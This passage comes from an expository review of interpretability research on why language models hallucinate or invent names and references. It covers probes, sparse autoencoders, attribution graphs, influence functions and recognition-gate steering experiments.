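A model that fails about half the time can therefore contain a part that nearly always succeeds. However, the mask was trained on sentences of the new type, so it may have learned some of the task itself. Kumon and Yanaka rely on earlier evidence that this kind of mask learns little of a task on its own.

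They then used concept erasure to test whether the subnetwork used grammar. This method alters the activations in each layer so that a linear classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them, while changing as little else as possible. When they erased all information about where phrases begin and end, accuracy on the sentences with indirect objects fell almost to zero, so the subnetwork depends on grammatical structure.

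Next, they erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. A fully compositional solution needs this information, so accuracy should again have fallen to zero, but it fell much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork also has a non-compositional method for getting these sentences right, although they don't identify it. This method appeared early in training. In translation, accuracy with the information erased hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 rounds of training, while the intact subnetwork's accuracy kept improving. The model therefore seems to have learned the compositional method more slowly.

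Erasure could give misleading results if it missed information that isn't encoded linearly or damaged unrelated abilities, so Kumon and Yanaka checked for both. After erasure, a classifier almost never recovered the full grammatical labels of a sentence, and word-for-word translation was nearly as accurate as before.

The training data also affected which route the model used. When Kumon and Yanaka added sentences in which clauses such as "who is singing" describe direct and indirect objects, the whole model's accuracy on the test sentences rose by about 40 percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammatical information, so the extra sentences had mainly strengthened the grammatical route. An invention that fits a rule could likewise come from the rule, a shortcut or both, and the balance may depend on how much evidence there is for the rule in the training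 text.

### From invented facts to invented names

These experiments mostly test false facts about entities that the researchers supplied, such as Raul, the strangers in the biographies and the points in the networks. A model that invents a scholar also has to produce the name. The same mechanisms could produce both the name and the false facts, since a model predicts the tokens of a person's name in the same way as those of a university, but none of these studies tests that.

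The models are also small. Zucchet and colleagues' models had 44 million parameters in most experiments and 400 million at most, Kumon and Yanaka's had six layers, and the model in Huang and colleagues' proofs had one. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter version that Smith and colleagues asked for references. Larger models can learn more elaborate rules and store more facts.

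For their biographies, Zucchet and colleagues drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million full names. The training data contained 64,000 people, so a model that picked each part at random would almost always produce a new name. Every combination is valid, so composition is enough here, as in the memory networks. To test whether a model can do more, a controlled study would need names that obey a rule, as the library labels do.

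## Reading internal states with probes and feature dictionaries

Experimenters can't choose the training text of a large model someone else trained, but they can record its activations as it writes if the weights are public. Researchers have trained probes to detect from these activations whether a name is false, and have used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. These features can look like the parts of an invented name, but that resemblance may not be evidence that the model composed the name from them.

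### Detecting a false name as the model writes it

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations token by token. They gave five open models thousands of prompts that call for specific details, including biographies, court cases and research topics with references. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for them and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated.

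For each token, the simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w contains a learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The result, p, estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong.

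Obeso and colleagues measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable the model found its own tokens | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| How widely it spread its probability over possible tokens | 0.74 | 0.71 |
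| How much ten alternative continuations differed in meaning | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Simple probe | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Probe trained together with small changes to the model | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The simple probe for the 70-billion-parameter model catches 65% of hallucinated entities at a threshold where it also wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In a response with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 13 hallucinated entities and eight supported ones.

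Some of the errors come from the labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 mistakes into rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unaltered entities. The labels also don't separate invention from misrecall, which is a bigger problem for studying invention. Claude's instructions required an entity to be both real and correct in its context, so a real journal that never published the cited paper gets the same label as a journal that doesn't exist. Probes trained on these labels learn to detect both kinds of error together. They may also detect errors in general, since the simple probe for the larger model reached an AUC of 0.86 on mathematics problems, which contain no entities to invent.

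The probes also worked on text from other models. When a model processed another model's responses, its probe's AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own responses. If Llama processes a name that Gemma invented, Llama's activations can't contain a record of how Gemma produced it, so the probe must be using something about the text, such as how unfamiliar the name is to Llama. A probe on a model's own output might also pick up traces of how the model produced the name, but the small difference in AUC suggests that such traces add little.

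### Errors that resemble recall

A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata. In one of their examples, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, but Obama has strong links with Chicago. A model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has no such association to draw on.

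To tell these errors apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama, with the model's own confidence for comparison:

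| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

This is because, in the later layers, the activations for unassociated errors resemble one another, probably because they contain little information about the subject and mostly reflect the sentence's wording. The activations for correct answers and associated errors vary much more from subject to subject, and the two groups overlap. Associated errors are also mostly about well-known subjects. They made up 14% of the answers about subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, but only 1% of those about subjects with the fewest.

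The overlap makes associated errors hard to prevent. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors. It also declined nearly 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Part of the overlap comes from how errors were labelled, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name at least as strongly as the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention. But they also ran a test that played no part in the labelling, in which they corrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token. This affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways.

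The Obama error is misrecall, because Chicago is a real city given as a wrong answer. But if the result carries over to invented works, the Williamson phantom should be hard for a probe to detect, because the author really is linked with the journal and the topic. A phantom by an unknown author in an obscure field should be easier to detect.

### Do models know when they will be wrong?

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) are more optimistic, concluding in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* that models encode in advance whether they will recall a fact correctly. They gave models unfinished sentences about footballers, films, cities and songs, and trained probes on the last token before the answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the probes had an average AUC of 0.90 and were right 82% of the time, compared with a baseline of 51%.

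Familiarity with an entity doesn't guarantee correct recall of facts about it. Gemma recalled some but not all of the facts tested for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in the dataset, so the probe had to distinguish between facts about the same film or footballer. The probe was fairly robust to an unrelated sentence before the prompt, which reduced its accuracy only to 79%, but other facts about the same entity reduced it to 65%.

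This result seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' only because the two papers' labels measure different things. Tamoyan and colleagues called a fact "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. A model can therefore rank the correct answer 300th, write something else and still count as knowing the fact. When a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, the correct answer, Honolulu, is probably still in its top 500. Tamoyan and colleagues would then count the fact as known, while Cheang and colleagues would count the answer as an associated error.

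The measurements are therefore compatible. The probes can detect whether the correct answer is available to the model, but not necessarily whether the model will choose it. Running Tamoyan and colleagues' probe on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors would test this directly. The two papers' interpretations do conflict, though, and the evidence favours Cheang and colleagues' view that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

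### Why recall is a separate question

Knowing that a model didn't recall an invented entity doesn't show whether it used composition or generalisation, because the entity can lack a stored original either way. Suppose a model of the library labels writes two labels that weren't in its training data. It produces 4-7-1 by adding the first two digits and 2-5-8 by joining familiar pairs. A probe for recall should treat both as unfamiliar.

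A probe trained on correct and incorrect labels might flag only 2-5-8, but a label's correctness doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

Blocking attention also doesn't show whether the model was adding the first two digits or using stored pairs, because hiding those digits when it chooses the third will change its choice either way. Cheang and colleagues' "associated" errors could likewise include errors from applying a learned regularity to a name, such as guessing someone's birthplace from the language of their surname.

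### More features for scrambled text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems better suited to the question because it gives a list of active features, called latents, rather than a single score. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to study what happens as a model's input becomes less meaningful. They shuffled text in chunks of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 1 words, and counted the active latents in each layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The count rose as the chunks got smaller. With single words shuffled, the ninth layer averaged 81 more active latents than with normal text. A vision model showed the same pattern when they shuffled pieces of images.

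Suresh and colleagues also gave the vision model 1.3 million images of random noise, trained SAEs only on the resulting activations, and then looked for real images that activated the SAEs' latents. For many latents, the images that activated them most strongly showed similar things. Adding some of these latents to the model's activations made it assign the corresponding label to all 32 unrelated test images. They conclude that models impose familiar concepts on inputs that don't contain them.

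In a third experiment, Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored how far each summary departed from its article. The latents that were active while Gemma read an article predicted 27% of the variation in these scores. For the 252 articles with the worst summaries, Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten most predictive of the 16,384 latents. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, where 1 is the worst possible. They had selected these articles for their high scores, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean if summaries vary from one run to the next.

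The extra latents are only weak evidence that invented names are composed. They are consistent with an uncertain model activating many loosely related concepts and combining some of them into a false answer. But scrambled text makes the model uncertain about the input, whereas a request for ten references on rural education is clear and the model simply can't recall enough papers. The summaries also test faithfulness to an article, and a summary can be unfaithful without inventing any entity.

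The count may also be higher because an SAE trained on normal text needs more latents to describe abnormal activations. Suppose an SAE has latents for "education" and "data", in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Normal text usually produces activations along one of these directions, so one latent is enough. If scrambled text produces (0.7, 0.7), the SAE needs both latents, even if the model processes that activation as a single unfamiliar state.

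### Does a list of latents show that a name was composed?

When a model invents a title about education and data, an SAE may show a latent for each topic. This does not establish that the model put the title together from those two parts, because the number of latents depends on how the SAE was trained.

SAE training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty. In Suresh and colleagues' version, the penalty is proportional to the total strength of the active latents, each of which has a direction of length 1. If education and data always occur together, the activation is always (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct it exactly with two latents of strength 1, for a total of 2, or with a single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71), for a total of 1.41. Training therefore favours the single latent, which represents both topics. If the topics also often occur separately, the SAE needs a latent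 for each.

The number of latents therefore partly reflects how often features occurred together in the SAE's own training text. An invented title didn't occur there, so the SAE is unlikely to have a latent just for that title and will usually need several, whether the model combined stored parts or followed a rule. The SAE is also unlikely to have a latent just for a real but obscure title, so several would be active even if the model had memorised that title word for word.

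An SAE can also split one feature into several latents. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of an earlier dictionary that had no general latent for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. If we counted each latent as a separate part, we would count prepositions twice.

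The latents may not be the units the model uses. Suppose a model represents the digits 0 to 9 as points around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and adds two digits by adding their angles. The 4 is at 144 degrees and the 7 is at 252. Their sum is 396 degrees, which is one full turn plus 36 degrees, the position of the 1. An SAE could represent this circle with ten latents, one for each digit. The latents would look like separate parts, although the model applies one rule to an angle.

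Two SAEs can also give different lists of features for the same activations. When Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on noise with different random seeds and settings, the sets of latents overlapped by 35% in the first three layers of the vision model and by 14% in the fifth and sixth. SAEs trained on normal data may agree more, but a claim about a name's parts should at least hold for more than one dictionary.

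### Which part belongs to which

Even a perfect list of features can leave out how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a model that represents a scene by adding a vector for each animal. The total is the same whether a duck is sitting on a capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck. The library labels have the same problem. The digits 1, 4 and 7 can form two valid labels, 4-7-1 and 7-4-1, and four invalid ones, including 1-4-7, so we can't tell whether a label obeys the rule if we know only which digits are present.

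Keeping track of which part belongs where is called binding. One of the methods that Wattenberg and Viégas describe transforms each vector according to its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x and y are the two items, and the matrices A and B mark their roles. For example, suppose Williamson is (1, 0) and Piattoeva is (0, 1), and that A puts the first author's vector in the first two of four places and B puts the second author's in the last two. "Williamson and Piattoeva" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Piattoeva and Williamson" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The two orders now give different vectors, but an SAE would probably find four latents for two people, one for each person in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

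Other methods multiply features instead of adding them, so that every pair has its own direction. With 10,000 features, this would give 100 million ordered pairs, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. A model might also link related words with arbitrary tags that change from one text to the next, which would give an SAE no consistent direction to find. In both cases, the SAE could show the separate parts and miss the relation between them. This would bias the evidence towards composition, because the generalisation account is a claim about such relations.

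### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's activity features can explain. The weak view is that many properties correspond to directions in activation space, and the success of probes supports it. The strong feature hypothesis is that activations consist entirely of such features and that the model computes with them. Inferring from a list of latents that a model composed an invented name from existing features requires assuming something close to the strong hypothesis.

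At least some latents affect the output, since Suresh and colleagues changed the vision model's labels by adding latents and improved Gemma's summaries by removing some. Tamoyan and colleagues found that individual latents from a public set of SAEs also distinguished known from forgotten facts, and that the latents' strength varied across layers in much the same way as the probes'.

These results show that latents can carry useful information and influence the output, but they don't establish the strong view. Wattenberg and Viégas note several cases in which the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best one for changing it. Echo features could explain this, if a probe reads one copy of a feature while the model relies on another. Even if removing a latent for the digit 4 changes the last digit of a library label, we still don't know whether the model used the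 4 in a sum or in a stored pair.

The objection about binding also has limits. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and report that a study of the image model CLIP found little sign of binding by multiplication. If models bind by adding transformed vectors, the relations may be recoverable. A researcher could look for a single matrix that turns many latents into their echoes, such as the latent for each person as first author into the latent for the same person as second author. Finding one would make the roles visible in the dictionary, but the researcher would still have to find out whether a rule connects what fills them.

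## Tracing an invented name to model components and to training text

A list of active features does not show how those features affected the output. Attribution methods estimate this. Some trace an output back through the model's components, and others trace it back to the training texts that made it more likely.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs in their current form at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One of their examples is a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. They gave a small 18-layer model this name, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They built the graph for this output in six steps:

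1. They trained a replacement for part of the model. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons, which process each token separately. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, therefore learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active for any token.

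2. They corrected the replacement for the prompt. The transcoder makes errors, so they added back the difference between its output and the real one. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values the model had used.

3. They calculated the connections. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.

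4. They pruned the graph, which can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained.

5. They grouped similar features by hand, such as three features that respond to the word "digital".

6. They suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the other groups and the output changed as the graph predicted.

The finished graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path promotes its word's first letter in the right position. Features that respond to being inside an acronym also contribute.

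The model is unlikely to have seen the acronym of a fictional organisation, so it followed a rule here. Separate paths, whose contributions add up in the graph, are enough to apply this rule because each letter of an acronym depends on only one word. This pattern might look like composition, but we can't conclude from separate paths alone that a model joined stored parts.

The library labels are harder because the last digit depends on both of the others. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one example of such a dependence. One path estimates the sum, and another finds its last digit. The second path includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

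The model needs intermediate features like this one because a feature's input is a sum. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would have to be above zero for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two inputs have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute. Its input for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must therefore also be above zero, so the feature would respond to a wrong sum.

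If a model completes 4-7 with a 1 by adding, its graph should contain intermediate features that depend on both digits. If it uses only stored pairs, the graph should show separate paths from the 4 and the 7, and neither should favour 1. Real graphs may be less clear. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2.

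### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, handles unfamiliar names. When given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, the model wrote "Pickleball". When asked the same question in chat, it apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

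In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. This is a recognition gate, an internal signal of familiarity that affects whether the model answers or declines.

Known-answer features can activate even when the model doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined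 without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, but boosting the known-answer features made it hallucinate.

These experiments explain whether the model answers, but they explain little about which name it gives. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model answered, but it named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess. They explain the choice of the ImageNet paper only as a plausible guess about someone who works on deep learning.

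The Karpathy error is also misrecall, since the paper exists. To study invention, a researcher could keep the gate open for an obscure author and build graphs for the title the model invents. This would take several graphs, because each explains a single token. The early tokens would probably be the most informative, because once a model has written "ImageNet Classification with", it can complete the famous title from memory, whoever the supposed author is.

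The evidence for the gate itself is incomplete. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

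### How far to trust a graph

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for the 18-layer model without prompt-specific corrections, on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next token only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match exactly but don't guarantee that the mechanisms match.

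Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by switching off features in the original model. The effect of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later but diverged more over further layers. Long chains of steps in the graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

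The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. This could matter for invented references. If a model writing a list copies the form of an earlier entry, attention determines which entry it copies, so the graph would show the copying but not why the model copied that entry.

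Other researchers can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds graphs for popular models with public weights. Neuronpedia hosts the interface and has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

### When partial answers add up to a false one

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how models recall facts, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They gave it 106prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component directly raised the score, or logit, of each possible next token. They could separate the components' effects because the final scores are approximately a linear function of the sum of the components' outputs.

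Some attention heads, the units that copy information from earlier tokens, attended mostly to the subject. They retrieved facts about it, even irrelevant ones, so a head might promote "basketball" when the question was which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads attended mostly to the relation and promoted many countries, whatever the subject. A third kind attended to both. The blocks of neurons also promoted many answers of the right type.

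The correct answer usually ranked first because it got support from both sides, while the runners-up often had support from only one. For the Colosseum, Italy came first, followed by Albania, which is a country, and Rome, which is associated with the Colosseum.

The same addition can produce a false answer. Suppose someone asks a model which journal published an article by Jane Ames, an imaginary researcher, on school dropout. The name and the topic contribute these scores:

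| Journal | From the name | From the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rural Schools* (correct) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| *Education Data* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| *Policy Review* | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Education Data* is only the second choice on each side but has the highest total. Each journal's probability is proportional to e raised to its total, so *Education Data* gets e³/(e³ + 2e²), or about 58%, and the others get 21% each. The model needs only two stored pairs to make this mistake, the author with the journal and the topic with the journal. If the options were title words instead of journals, the result could be a title that nobody wrote.

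Addition can also carry out a rule, though. In a toy example from Chughtai and colleagues, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the model answers yes if the total is more than 1.5. It will classify 7,002 correctly even if that number was not in its training data. To choose between the composition and generalisation accounts, we need to know whether each contribution comes from a stored association or from a property the model computes.

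Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that recall circuits run in only one direction, so a model that can recall a paper's author from its title may be unable to recall the title from the author. This could help explain errors like the Karpathy one, since a model could recognise the author and go on to answer without being able to recall a paper.

The study doesn't test false answers directly, because it included only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten. Its method also counts only direct effects on the output, so it underestimates components that work mainly by changing later components. A causal test of Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Michael Jordan and basketball supports the general picture. Suppressing either the features for "sport" or those for Michael Jordan strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group of features.

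### Invented parts of web pages

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace inventions in a more realistic setting, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operating live websites. At each step, the model received a task, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions, and was told to choose only from the list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type in a search box that wasn't among the options.

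Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions as if that layer were the last. When the model invented an action, the predictions in later layers often converged on a generic label such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The Chinese word for "search" commonly appeared a few layers before the English one, so the model may have computed the concept before the word.

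The invented label "Search" looks like generalisation, since most websites have a search box and the model acted as if this one did too. But "Search" is so common that the model could have stored it as a default, like the name Elena Vasquez. Another invented label, "Search make, model, or keyword", suits a car website better, but the model could have memorised it from a similar site.

The researchers mostly failed to find the responsible components. Amplifying single blocks of neurons or adding noise to single attention heads could turn valid actions into invalid ones, but the results were often meaningless strings rather than plausible labels. The best combination of changes corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid.

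They also tested which part of the prompt mattered when the model invented a search action. Adding noise to the list of available actions reduced the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. The invention therefore depended on the listed actions, although the researchers couldn't identify which property of the list was responsible. In a separate test, they reran the model with its original, valid choice removed from the list, and it invented an action 38% of the time.

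A probe could predict an invented action before the model started writing, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the inventions and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but it worked much less well after a small change to the list's format. Even when this steering works, it doesn't explain why the model chose "Search".

### Searching the training text

None of these methods shows where the model learned its associations or rules. If the training text is public, a researcher can search it for the whole invented name, then for its parts, then for pairs of parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes a search tool called OLMoTrace, which looks for the longest stretches of an output that also occur word for word in the training data.

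If a search of the training text finds the whole name, the model may have copied it. *PhantomBench* used this kind of search to discard names that already existed. If the search finds only the parts, it matters whether pairs of them also appear together. In the library example, a search would find all three pairs from the invalid label 2-5-8 but none from the valid label 4-7-1. A model that regularly writes valid labels with no familiar pairs must be using something other than stored pairs.

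A match is harder to interpret with real titles. Almost any readable title consists of phrases that occur somewhere in trillions of words, so finding them doesn't show that the model used those passages. A control would run the same search on titles that people made up for the purpose. If their phrases match the training text just as often, the matches for the model's titles are not evidence of composition. A missing pair isn't conclusive either, because the model could have learned the association from a paraphrase or a translation.

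### Associations between stretches of text

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a way to add up the associations that favour a false answer. A subsequence is a set of tokens in their original order, possibly with gaps between them. If the false and the correct answer are about equally common overall, the theory predicts a hallucination when

Σ Ψ(false answer, s) > Σ Ψ(correct answer, s)

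Here, s ranges over the subsequences of the prompt, and Ψ measures how strongly each one is associated with an answer. Often a single subsequence dominates the sum. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o relies on a short subsequence that is more common in the training data and gets the answer wrong. In other cases, no subsequence is strongly associated with either answer. This is probably common for obscure authors, and small differences could then determine what the model writes.

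Whether this supports composition depends on where we measure the associations. If we measure them in the training labels, the sum gives no reason to complete "4-7" with a 1, so a model that reliably does so would be a counterexample. But if we measure them in the model's own outputs, "4-7" is strongly associated with 1 for any model that reliably completes it that way, including one that adds the digits. The inequality would then only redescribe what the model does. The sum also counts overlapping subsequences separately, such as "Andrej", "Karpathy" and "Andrej Karpathy", so it may count the same evidence several times.

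### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the probability of an output would change if a particular text had counted slightly more in training. It can therefore detect texts that affected the output without sharing any words with it. The influence of a training text z on an output y is approximately

influence = g_y · H⁻¹ g_z

The gradient g_y is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make y more likely, and g_z is the same for z. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, H has no effect, and g_y is (1, 1). A text with gradient (2, 0) then has an influence of 2, and one with gradient (0.1, 0.1) has an influence of 0.2, so ten texts like the second have the same total influence as one like the first.

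If a model composed an invented reference from parts, most of the influence should come from a few training texts for each part or pair of parts. If the model followed a rule, many texts with the same form should each contribute a little, including texts that share no parts with the reference.

The number of influential texts is not enough to tell the accounts apart, because common parts also have many sources. A model could have learned the surname Smith from millions of pages. Texts that share the rule but none of the parts are more informative. For example, the label 2-5-7 follows the same addition rule as 4-7-1 but has no digit in the same place. If the model learned to add, training on 2-5-7 should raise the probability of 1 after 4-7 more than that of, say, 2. If it learned only pairs, 2-5-7 should make no such difference. The comparison with 2 matters because any label can teach a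 model the three-digit format.

A researcher could first try the method on cases that are easier to interpret. For a question about a country's capital, the most influential texts should include some that state the answer. For a sum that doesn't occur in the training text, worked examples with other numbers should have more influence, and the same examples should help with many different sums. The researcher could then compare the influences on an invented title with both patterns.

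The estimates are approximate because the matrix H is too large to compute in full. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries. Barez and colleagues cover several alternatives, including simpler versions of the matrix and methods that use the model's state at different points in training. Each approximation could miss weak influences, which are the kind expected under the generalisation account.

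The formula also considers one text at a time. If a thousand pages link an author with a journal, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but the model couldn't have learned the link if all of them were missing. The formula would then spread the influence thinly over many texts, even though the model had only stored the pairing of author and journal. A researcher could check this by retraining the model without the whole group of pages, but this is practical only for small models.

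## Changing internal states to see what an invented name depends on

Researchers can change a model's internal state while it processes a question, without retraining it, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments test whether the model answers or declines. A technique known as the attribute swap could test where the details of an invented name or entity come from.

### Making a model recognise a stranger

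Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a recognition gate in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, before Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

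They then used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that respond to unfamiliar names. Each latent got a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A latent that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. The researchers also searched for latents that respond to known names. A latent could score well on films only because of a quirk of film titles, so they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers.

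The unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are altered names of a famous person, film and song. Almost all the parts of these names are familiar, so the latent seems to depend on whether the whole name is familiar.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a latent's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question, while adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell much further when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in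 Llama 3.1 8B.

The smaller model normally declines to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented facts about him when the researchers boosted the known-entity latent. In another example, it declined to answer a question about a real star when they boosted the unknown-entity latent.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also worked in the chat version, so chat training probably reused a familiarity signal that the model already had.

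### What the gate leaves open

The same latent responds to films, cities, songs and players, so it can't specify Wilson Brown's birthplace. Similarly, boosting a familiarity signal could make a model of the library labels complete 4-7, but the model could get the last digit by either adding or guessing.

The gate may still affect the details indirectly. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads which retrieve facts about a subject attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity latent increased it. A model that treats an invented name as familiar may therefore draw more on whatever it associates with parts of that name.

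An example in *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), fits this idea. They wrote 1,510 questions in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and law, balanced between real and made-up entities. They recorded Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 14, just before it began to answer, and computed a direction that separates the made-up entities from the real ones. One question was about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist. Without steering, Llama listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. When steered towards invention, it listed loss of motor function and changes in bone structure. "Osseous" means bony, so the second answer fits both halves of the name.

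This is only one example, and it fits both accounts. Llama may associate "osseous" with bones, or it may have learned that names of disorders often list the affected body parts.

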